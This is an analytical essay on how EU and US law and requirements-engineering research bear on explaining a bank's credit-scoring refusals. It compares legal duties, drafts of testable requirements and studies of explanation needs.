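The law may require a lender in the European Union or the United States to give true reasons for refusing a loan, even if those reasons don't lead to better loans. The laws differ in who must explain what, to whom and for what purpose. The table shows how the main duties apply to the bank and its credit scorer.

| Legal duty | Who explains | To whom | What | Purpose |
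|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The scorer's maker | The bank | What the scores mean, how accurate they are and where they fail | The bank can use the scores appropriately |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The scorer's maker | The officers who oversee the scorer | Its limits, how to interpret its output and the danger of over-reliance | Officers can prevent harm, if necessary by overriding a score |
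| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision | The applicant, on request | Which of her data counted, and how | She can contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The bank | The applicant, on request | The scorer's role and the main elements of the decision | She can exercise her rights |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The bank | The applicant | The specific main reasons for the refusal | She can improve her position and notice discrimination |

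None of these duties requires applicants to trust the scorer. A bank could meet them all and still leave every applicant suspicious, and a misleading letter would break the law even if it persuaded every applicant to trust the scorer.

### Trust as an aim of the AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation that entered into force in 2024, imposes stricter rules on riskier uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the rules aim to foster "trustworthy AI in Europe" and that Europeans will be able to trust what AI has to offer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the original aims as promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Legislators therefore hope that AI will deserve trust and that people will use it more.

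The Commission's page also gives a more specific reason for regulating opaque systems. If nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it may be hard to tell whether the decision unfairly disadvantaged someone. This reason would hold even if everyone trusted the system, and it is closer to what the Act's individual articles require.

The Act calls a company that develops an AI system a provider and an organisation that uses one a deployer. If the bank buys its scorer from a software company, that company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds its own scorer, it is both. Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but excepts systems that detect financial fraud. This exception fits Robbins's view that a refused loan needs an explanation but a bank's fraud detector does not.

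### What the maker must tell the bank

The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text of the first duty, which requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" and to supply clear instructions.

Most of the information required in the instructions is evidence of performance. The provider must state the accuracy it found in testing, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. The bank should therefore learn if the scorer does badly on self-employed applicants. London and other defenders of testing ask for much the same information.

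Only one item in the list directly mentions explaining outputs. It requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose scorer has no such ability might argue that the item does not apply, but it would still have to show that the bank can interpret the scores. The article does not specify what that requires. An officer who knows that one in five borrowers with a score of 20 per cent will default can interpret the score in one sense, but she cannot tell whether it is wrong about a particular applicant.

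Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that these people can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
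- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it.

A provider that designed a panel of reasons to make officers trust the scorer more could be working against the second item. The article has no matching warning about people who reject good advice, so it covers only half of appropriate reliance. Article 13's requirement that deployers use the output "appropriately" could cover the other half.

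Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Every officer could pass a quiz on it and still accept as many wrong recommendations as before. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should require awareness instead of regulating the risk of bias directly. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects the setting where people use a system. For example, a software company cannot stop a manager at the bank from questioning every override.

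As a deployer, the bank has its own related duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An officer who has to defend every override may have that authority formally but not in practice.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Articles 13 and 14 give the applicant no explanation. To get one, she must turn first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

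Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences.

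These rights may apply even though an officer at the bank makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. That case involved an outside agency, but the same reasoning could apply to a bank whose officers follow nearly every score. The bank's record of overrides could help to show whether a person really decided. Over-reliance would then have legal as well as financial consequences, because it could give applicants rights that they would lack if officers exercised their own judgement.

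### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that CK's credit score was good and that she took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority.

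An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. A second court, in Vienna, had to enforce that ruling and asked the Court of Justice what the company had to hand over. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna court thought CK should receive at least the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula and the values the company had assigned to her.

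According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how.

This standard requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. The words "actually applied" rule out invented reasons, even plausible ones. The applicant must also be able to understand the explanation well enough to use it.

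A bare formula fails the second part, because the Court held that communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. It connects both points to the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. An applicant who received a formula with 300 terms would have a complete and accurate description of the scorer but still not know what to contest.

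The Court suggested that an explanation might work if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could write, "Without the two missed payments, the scorer would have put your risk at 12 per cent, and we would have granted the loan." Analysts can check such a sentence by rerunning the scorer. A similar sentence about an applicant's debts would also tell her what paying them off would achieve. The shares that SHAP calculates can misstate this effect.

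Such statements are limited because many different changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the bank would have to choose which to mention. It could pick the change that is easiest to defend and leave out the postcode. The Court wrote only that such information "could" be appropriate, so a letter with one accurate statement may still fall short if it omits how the bank used other data.

### Trade secrets

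Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets limited what it could disclose. The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's protected data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and determines how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national provisions, such as Austria's, that deny access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

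In the bank's goal model, explaining refusals had a "hurt" link to the secrecy of the scoring formula. Under the judgment, the bank no longer makes the final decision on that conflict. The judgment may also reduce the conflict, since the applicant does not need a list of formulas. The bank can often tell her which facts counted and what would have changed the result without revealing enough for a competitor to copy the scorer.

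The Court's test did not depend on whether CK trusted the assessment. An explanation that convinced her the assessment was absurd would have met the test, as long as the explanation was accurate and she could use it to object.

### What legal experts made of explanations

Computer scientists cannot determine alone whether current explanation methods meet this standard. In *The Explanation Dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues used an online questionnaire and follow-up interviews to learn what legal experts and practitioners expected of explanations under the GDPR. They showed them explanations from a hypothetical credit case, which the experts found hard to understand and lacking in information.

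Another problem raised in the study is that the company giving an explanation and the person receiving it have different interests. The bank chooses the method, the wording and the facts to include, and it benefits if the applicant finds nothing to contest. This qualitative study cannot show how many lawyers share these concerns or how a court would rule. But it suggests that a bank should not assume a standard tool's output will satisfy the law, since people trained to read difficult documents had trouble with it.

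### Article 86 and decisions that people make

If an officer studies the file and reaches her own decision, the applicant may have no GDPR right to an explanation of the score. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many such cases. As the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out, it applies when:

1. a deployer makes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
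2. the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
3. she considers that this harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The third condition depends on her own view of the harm, so the bank cannot dismiss her request merely because it disagrees.

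The Act would still cover the scorer even though an officer was involved. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk whether or not a human is involved. The weight given to the score may still matter, because the Act's recital on the right to an explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. Article 86 itself does not contain that word.

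Article 86 also differs from the GDPR in what the explanation must contain. Suppose the officer refused a loan partly because of the score and partly because she doubted a letter from the applicant's employer. An account of the scorer's logic would omit the letter, but the letter is surely a main element of the decision. Article 86 may require less in another respect, since the bank might describe the scorer's role without saying much about how it reached the score. For example, "The scorer put your risk at 20 per cent and our limit is 15" describes that role. Under the recital, however, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and this example gives the applicant very little to work with.

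BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet standard should apply here too, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both rights exist so that people can use other rights. The argument is reasonable, although the Court was interpreting only the GDPR. BEUC also wants the explanation to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authority that supervises the system. A refusal letter could hardly contain the bank's validation records, so the bank would probably have to provide a second document.

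BEUC also recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. As the article stands, the applicant has to ask, and may never do so if they do not know that the bank used a scorer.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, therefore says it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, may displace it further. It lets consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing request a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and a review of the decision.

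Governments sometimes mention trust in connection with Article 86. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, suggests that high legal and ethical standards can strengthen consumers' trust in a company and in AI. But the ministry says the right matters because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

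The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including credit scorers. For high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028.

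The effect on Article 86 is less clear. It is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the Omnibus did postpone Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk. The bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

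The bank has a stronger argument in the amended Article 111. For high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date. Every scoring system in use today predates that, so on a literal reading no private lender yet has to give an explanation under Article 86, and some never will for their current systems. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital about it discusses selling and certifying systems and does not mention the rights of the people they affect.

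A bank could use the same exemption by launching its scorer before the deadline and then leaving the design alone, but this would be a poor plan because the model has to keep up with the economy. A significant redesign would bring the scorer under all the postponed duties at once, and the bank would then have to add explanations to a system that wasn't built to provide them.

The GDPR applies throughout, and the Omnibus on AI does not change it. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a separate regulation, which the European Parliament was still considering in August 2026, according to Kowalski.

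### The missing standards

Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting harmonised standards, which translate the Act's requirements into technical ones. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

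According to the Omnibus regulation, the original date had become unworkable because the standards were delayed, guidance was missing, and national authorities were not in place on time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also reports that delays to the standards shaped the decision. The regulation calls on the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time but sets no date for the standards. For now, a team that wants to prove that officers can "correctly interpret" a score has to devise its own test.

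Even once the standards are published, the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems will cover only the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, such as those in Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is outside that section, so a provider could follow every standard and the bank could still send an applicant an inadequate explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit either to state its specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant that she can request them. The Virginia Credit Union League says the goal is to prevent discrimination and to help consumers understand a refusal so that they can improve their position.

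Regulation B expressly bars lenders from explaining a refusal only by stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The sentence "We refused your application because your score was below the level we require" would not count as a statement of reasons, even though it might reassure some applicants.

The official commentary on the regulation also requires the lender to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with credit. Its example is the age of a car. The lender must give such a reason even though it could easily lower the applicant's trust. The American duty is weaker than the European one in one respect. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against the applicant, whereas the Court of Justice requires an account of how the company used her data.

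Regulation B comes with sample forms on which lenders can tick common reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, addressed the use of these forms with AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023). It concluded that lenders may not rely on the checklist if the listed reasons do not specifically and accurately identify the reasons for their decision. For example, a bank that refused an applicant because of their postcode cannot tick "length of employment" as the nearest fit if the form has no box for postcodes.

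Lenders must still give specific reasons in 2026 because the statute and the regulation require them, with or without a circular. The circular's own standing is less certain. Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* reports that the Bureau withdrew a number of guidance documents in May 2025, many of them about this Act or Regulation B. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a May 2026 circular that reaffirms the duty for machine-learning models, but its number and subject closely match those of a May 2022 circular, so the year may be a mistake. The Bureau also amended Regulation B in 2026. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* describes changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, which are separate from the rules on notices.

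### In which sense the law makes explainability a requirement

Of the three senses of "a requirement in its own right", the law most clearly supports the one in which explainability is mandatory. An American lender must be ready to give its reasons for every refusal, and a European lender must explain automated decisions to applicants who ask. It is premature to call explainability mandatory among the provider's duties towards the bank, because Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to credit scorers.

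The law also gives the bank good reason to specify explainability separately. Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to explain its assessment, and would have done so even if the assessment had been perfectly accurate. A scorer can therefore pass every performance test and still leave the bank in breach. No law dictates how the bank organises its specification, but a team that recorded explanations only under "accuracy" or "customer trust" could easily miss a legal duty that neither heading covers.

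The stated purposes of these laws are all benefits that follow from an explanation, such as using a score properly, contesting a decision or noticing discrimination, so the laws do not show that explainability is valuable in itself. Yet the duties apply even when those benefits are absent. Under the GDPR, the refused applicant who is about to move abroad and has no mistake to correct can still demand an explanation of an automated refusal, without having to show that it would do her any good.

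## How each view changes the written requirement

Once the bank's project team knows its legal duties, it still has to turn "the scorer shall be explainable" into a testable requirement. The wording depends on what the team thinks explanations are for. The table gives three drafts of the requirement for the letter the bank sends to refused applicants. The thresholds in this section are illustrative, and a real bank would have to set its own.

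| Purpose | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Refused applicants shall trust the scorer. | In a survey of 200 refused applicants who have read their letters, average trust is at least 3.5 on a five-point scale. |
| Good grounds | The bank shall give refused applicants evidence that justifies the belief that the scorer works properly. | Independent testers find that default rates are within two percentage points of the scorer's estimates for each main group of borrowers, and that at least 95 of 100 sampled letters give the real reasons. Outside reviewers agree that the letter and an enclosed summary of the tests would give a typical applicant good grounds for the belief. |
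| Understanding | A refused applicant shall be able to state the main real reasons for her refusal and a change that would have led to approval. | After reading their own letters, at least 80 of 100 refused applicants can do both in their own words. Analysts check the answers against the scorer. |

The good-grounds draft follows the two-part definition of trustworthiness by Kästner and colleagues. The testers check whether the scorer works properly, and the reviewers judge whether an applicant would be justified in believing that it does. The reviewers have the harder job, because no instrument measures whether a belief is justified.

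For the understanding draft, analysts need a way to identify the real reasons. They could replace one fact in an application with a typical value, rerun the scorer, and count the fact as a main reason if the estimated risk falls by at least three percentage points. This method misses some reasons, because if heavy debts or missed payments would each be enough for a refusal, changing either one alone has no effect. The analysts must therefore also test pairs of facts. Applicants have to answer in their own words because anyone can copy a phrase from a letter without understanding it.

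People who put tested performance first would keep the check on default rates, add a trial of the bank's final decisions, and make the letters optional.

### Four letters

Suppose that average trust among refused applicants was 3.1 before the bank sent any reasons. It then tries four letters, with these invented results:

- The false letter gives "short employment history" as the reason, although the postcode mostly determined the refusals. Applicants find the reason plausible, and trust rises to 3.9.
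- The revealing letter truthfully states that the scorer treated a blank box for "other income" as no income at all. Applicants understand it, and trust falls to 2.6.
- The unreadable letter lists the real reasons as database field names. Nobody understands it, and trust stays at 3.1.
- The plain letter gives the real reasons clearly, and the scorer has no fault. Applicants understand it, but trust stays at 3.1.

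| Letter | Trust draft | Good-grounds draft | Understanding draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Passes | Fails, because the letters do not give the real reasons | Fails, because applicants repeat a reason that is not real |
| Revealing | Fails | Fails until the bank repairs the scorer | Passes |
| Unreadable | Fails | Fails, unless the summary of the tests gives good enough grounds without the letter | Fails |
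| Plain | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Only the false letter meets the trust target. The example was built to produce this result, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. A clear, true letter about a good scorer could also reach 3.5.

The revealing letter satisfies the understanding draft but not the good-grounds draft. Because the letter meets the understanding draft even though the scorer is faulty, a bank that adopted this draft would need a separate requirement for accuracy. Under the good-grounds draft, the bank would have to repair the scorer, since changing the letter would not be enough to pass.

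### How a trust target can reward a misleading explanation

*How do I fool you?* (2019) sets out the problem in symbols. It gives an explanation *E* the value *O(E)* = 1 if a user who sees it trusts the model, and gives the model *B* the value *O\*(B)* = 1 if it is in fact trustworthy. An explanation is misleading when

*O(E) = 1 and O\*(B) = 0.*

A trust survey estimates how often *O(E)* equals 1 across many applicants. The survey does not measure *O\*(B)*, so a misleading explanation counts as a success.

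The argument against using trust as the only target can be set out as follows:

1. The scorer passes or fails on the trust that applicants report.
2. Applicants usually cannot tell real reasons from plausible invented ones.
3. Two equally convincing letters therefore get the same result, even if only one is true.
4. True reasons cost money to establish, and some of them lower trust.
5. A team that has to meet only the trust target therefore has an incentive to use invented reasons whenever the real ones are expensive or unflattering.

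A bank can mislead applicants without anyone intending to. Suppose it tests twenty wordings of a letter and keeps the one that scores highest on trust. If vague or flattering wordings score better than accurate ones, the bank will end up with a misleading letter. When trust falls, the team can spend months repairing the system that scores applicants or an afternoon rewriting the letter, and either could bring trust back up.

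*Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry about the second step. In the study, ChatGPT 3.5 and four requirements engineers wrote explanations in response to 58 reviews of the Spotify app. Fourteen users chose between the versions without knowing who had written them. They often preferred the AI's explanations for their clarity and style, but correctness remained a problem. The model used general knowledge and had no access to how the app worked, much like a language model that writes a refusal letter without access to the scorer. Newer models make fewer mistakes but write better, so style could still hide the mistakes that remain.

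The bank has a good long-term reason to be honest, because a journalist or a court may discover the real role of the postcode, and trust will then collapse. But the acceptance test takes place before launch, so it cannot take into account trust lost in a scandal three years later.

Another reply is to set a better trust target. The bank could show one group of volunteers letters about the real scorer, show another group letters about a deliberately spoiled version, and require trust to be at least half a point higher in the first group. The false letter would fail because it reassures people equally about both versions. This target is much closer to appropriate trust. But it may be too strict, because even a faithful letter describes only one decision and may not show how good the scorer is overall.

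### Measuring trust as a separate requirement

The bank still has good reasons to measure trust. Applicants who distrust a good scorer may go to a more expensive lender, and a test of understanding would not reveal this. A fall in trust can also be the first sign of a fault that the engineers missed. If self-employed applicants suddenly trust the scorer less than others do, they may have noticed a fault that no one tested for.

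The bank can get these benefits without making a high score a condition of acceptance. It could write: "The bank shall survey refused applicants' trust every quarter and investigate any fall of more than 0.3 points." The bank would meet this requirement by investigating, whatever the cause of the fall. The revealing letter would trigger an investigation, which would lead to the blank income box.

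A bank that also wants a minimum level of trust could apply that target only to letters that have passed the tests for truth and understanding. The false letter would never reach the trust survey. The plain letter would reach it and miss the target, and the bank could then improve its complaints service or publish an audit, but it could not remove true reasons from the letter to raise trust.

### Finding out what people need to understand

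The understanding draft assumes that refused applicants want to know the main reasons and what would have changed the result, which the bank can check only by asking them. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of asking in a study of personnel software at a large German IT consulting company. The table shows the results for sessions in which employees first answered freely and then saw a checklist of types of explanation need.

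| Method | People | Distinct needs | Needs per person | Needs per hour of people's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Online survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

Interviews produced the most per hour, and the survey produced the most in total. The hourly figures exclude the time spent sorting the answers afterwards, so they probably overstate the survey's efficiency. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished and 188 gave usable answers.

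About 23 per cent of the needs in the survey were repeats. Obaidi and colleagues treat this as redundancy, but repeats would help the bank decide what to explain first. The most common need came up 17 times, and nine interviews could not have shown how common it was. However, the interviews found 105 needs that neither of the other methods did.

The checklist worked better when people saw it late. The nine interviewees who saw it late named 133 distinct needs, while nine others who saw it from the start named 105 in almost the same time. With groups this small, some of the difference could be due to who was in each group. The likely explanation is that an early checklist narrows what people think of, while a late one reminds them of what they forgot. The late group didn't mention security or privacy until they saw the checklist, and then they named three such needs.

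The bank could start by interviewing a dozen refused applicants, several loan officers and the staff who handle complaints. Asking applicants what they did after opening the letter and where they got stuck avoids the "why-not mentality" of people who agree to any explanation they are offered. A short survey could then show which needs are common. Refused applicants may be harder to recruit than employees, and those who agree to talk may be angrier or better informed than the rest.

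### Writing the requirement

Once a need for explanation has been identified, it still has to be written as a requirement. The 2026 guideline by Obaidi and colleagues lists ten properties that a well-written explainability requirement should have: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. The researchers collected 24 candidate properties from the literature and compared them with what three developers said in interviews. They then had 20 practitioners rate a slightly shorter list.

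By this guideline, the understanding draft needs more work. It lacks singularity, because it combines two abilities that could fail separately, and it lacks terminological clarity, because it does not define "main". The bank could split it into three requirements:

1. Each refusal letter shall list every main reason, meaning every fact or pair of facts whose replacement by typical values would lower the estimated risk by at least three percentage points.
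2. After reading their letters, at least 80 of 100 refused applicants shall be able to state their main reasons in their own words.
3. After reading their letters, at least 80 of 100 refused applicants shall be able to name a change that would have led to approval.

The division also shows which requirements each letter fails. The false letter fails the first. The unreadable letter meets the first once someone translates its field names, but it fails the other two.

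Obaidi and colleagues built the guideline into a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests corrections. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 51 seconds to write a requirement by hand and 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool, which is 23.5 per cent less time. They always wrote by hand first, so practice may account for part of the difference. Eighteen developers found no significant difference in quality between the two sets of requirements. The tool used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models, but even with a better model, somebody would still have to ask refused applicants what they need.

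Another method writes the requirement and its test together. In behaviour-driven development, a team describes each behaviour as a scenario with a starting situation, an event and an expected result, marked "Given", "When" and "Then". The first of the three requirements could become:

- Given an application whose estimated risk is above the bank's limit
- When the bank refuses it
- Then the letter lists every main reason.

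Software can run such scenarios as tests. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, propose using them as explanations too. In their example, a scenario states that adding two inputs gives their sum. If someone asks why 5 and 10 gave 15, the system finds that scenario, fills in the numbers and returns it as the reason.

This would work well for the parts of the lending process that people wrote as rules. If the specification has a scenario where the bank refuses any application with a risk above 15 per cent, the system can explain a refusal by citing the applicant's estimated risk of 20 per cent. It could not explain why the estimate was 20 per cent, because the scorer learned that from past loans and nobody wrote a scenario for it. The explanation also describes what the designers specified, so it is true of the running system only if the tests pass. The second and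 third requirements fit the same format, but people have to carry out their "Then" steps.

### Choosing what to measure

In *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues distinguish four levels of explainability. At level 1, a system has no explainability. At level 2, it detects that someone may need an explanation and collects the relevant data. At level 3, it explains a particular case, and at level 4, it explains how a result depends on various factors on average. The refusal letter needs level 3, and the regulator's dossier needs level 4.

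They also give explainability requirements a general form. The stakeholder chooses a threshold *ε*, and the quality *Q* of an explanation must reach it:

*Q ≥ ε*

The bank's second requirement has this form. *Q* is the share of applicants who can state their main reasons, and *ε* is 0.8.

The formula makes a requirement testable, but how useful the test is depends on the choice of *Q*. In one example from Bersani and colleagues, a nurse rates explanations of a hospital robot from 1 to 5, and the requirement is an average rating of at least 4. The bank's false letter could pass such a test as easily as it meets a trust target. Another of their examples avoids relying on anyone's impressions by measuring how closely several explanation tools agree. This would catch unstable explanations, but tools that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer.

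The nine supporting requirements that Leue and colleagues place under explainability offer a way to choose several measures instead of one. They separate the correctness of an explanation from its content, which the reader must be able to interpret, and its presentation, which the reader must be able to follow. The false letter fails on correctness and the unreadable letter on presentation, so a bank that recorded only one quality score would not know which to rewrite and which to translate. The nine requirements are deliberately abstract, and the paper gives no thresholds or test procedures for them.

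Some applications may not need to test whether an explanation is true. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) discuss a service robot that surprises its user. They suggest that it may be better to give her an explanation she will accept than a true one, as long as it fits the behaviour she is likely to see. For compliance and investigating failures, they require explanations that come from the actual decision process. They add that users may not be able to tell the two kinds apart, so the specification has to state which kind the system must provide. The refusal letter belongs with compliance. Even for the robot, their advice is risky, because a user who relies on an explanation that is only plausible will be wrong when the robot meets a new situation.

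### What practitioners in regulated industries ask for

Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten requirements engineers for *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*. The engineers worked in industries such as aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy, but none worked in banking. All ten had used AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams, and three had stopped using them.

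Nine of the ten complained that it was unclear how the tools reached their results. One said a design phase planned for two weeks took nearly six because the team had to check everything by hand. Another said checking took longer than doing the work manually from the start would have. A third did not show the diagrams to outside stakeholders, because the team could not explain them.

They considered automatic source tracing the most important feature. It would let an engineer click on part of a diagram and see the sentence in the requirements that led to it. They also wanted justifications that referred to their own industry's standards, and checks for missing safety elements. A medical-device engineer described a tool that had assumed a default delay before an alert went to someone more senior. With source tracing, an engineer could have seen that no requirement supported that delay.

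Shah and colleagues present trust as necessary for adoption. But the features the engineers asked for would help them check a tool's work and defend it to an auditor, so they are closer to the good-grounds draft than to a trust target. If an engineer used one of these features to find an unsupported delay, the feature would have worked, but the engineer would probably trust the tool less.

The study probably attributes too many problems to missing explanations. Many of the complaints were about plain errors, such as a diagram that omitted the link between a car's brakes and its central controller. A tool that gave perfect explanations but left out the link would still need correcting, although engineers might find the mistake sooner. The researchers also relied on reports from a small group recruited through LinkedIn and did not watch anyone work.

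The bank could adapt source tracing to its letters by writing, "A complaints officer shall be able to open the record behind any reason in a refusal letter within 30 seconds." If an applicant said a missed payment was not hers, the officer could check at once where it came from.

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* reports interviews with 14 machine-learning practitioners at 11 companies. They often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models but usually had to devise something else for other stakeholders. They had trouble communicating with non-technical people and lacked a standard approach. A bank whose data scientists already produce SHAP charts may therefore have done little of the work that a refusal letter requires.

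*Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems* (Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto, 2026) reports that most studies deal with eliciting and analysing explainability requirements, and fewer with the later steps of specifying, validating and managing them. The AI specialists interviewed for the paper handled explainability case by case. The paper proposes a development process with set roles and documents for explainability, but this has had only an initial assessment by two specialists.

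### Recording the purpose and deciding what to drop

A requirement can remain in force after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left. In *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024) present a way to record such reasons, which they developed with partners in finance and education. In one of two small pilots, they applied it to a British bank that approves or rejects most loan applications automatically. They recorded nine things about each explanation, including its source, goal, recipient and criticality. The source can be a law, official guidance or the organisation's own policy, and the criticality is either "mandatory" or "recommended".

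Using some of these headings, the bank could keep a record like the one below. The last column is an addition to the typology.

| Requirement | Source | Goal | Criticality | The bank may drop it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal letter gives the main real reasons | Law | Applicants can contest refusals | Mandatory | No law requires it and no other goal remains |
| The officers' panel gives reasons for each score | Bank policy | Officers catch wrong scores | Recommended | A trial shows that they catch as many without it |
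| The application form explains "income" | Interviews with applicants | Applicants enter the right figure | Recommended | They make no more mistakes on a redesigned form without it |
| The letter describes how the bank tested the scorer | Bank policy | Applicants trust the scorer | Recommended | Something cheaper raises trust as much |

The entry about the form is an example of what Obaidi and colleagues call system adaptation, which means changing the system so that people no longer need an explanation. If the bank replaces the box marked "income" with one marked "monthly pay after tax", it can delete the old explanation without anyone losing anything.

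Dropping the officers' panel is harder to justify. The bank would need evidence from a trial rather than a manager's impression that officers never look at it. It would also have to confirm that officers could still interpret the scores without the panel, as the AI Act will require. Officers may also have found other uses for the panel, such as answering applicants' questions by telephone.

One explanation often has several goals. In the loan pilot, Tsakalakis and colleagues listed the reasons for a decision under justification, fairness and contestability. The bank should therefore drop an explanation only if no law requires it and each of its recorded goals either has been abandoned or has a tested substitute.

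This rule does not cover the view that the bank owes applicants its reasons regardless of the effects. On this view, nothing can substitute for the explanation. Yet the typology would classify an explanation that no law or governance rule requires as "recommended", and a team short of money will look to cut recommended items first. The bank could make the explanation mandatory through an internal rule. It should then record the moral reason beside the rule, or a later team may mistake the rule for a legal duty and delete it when the law changes.
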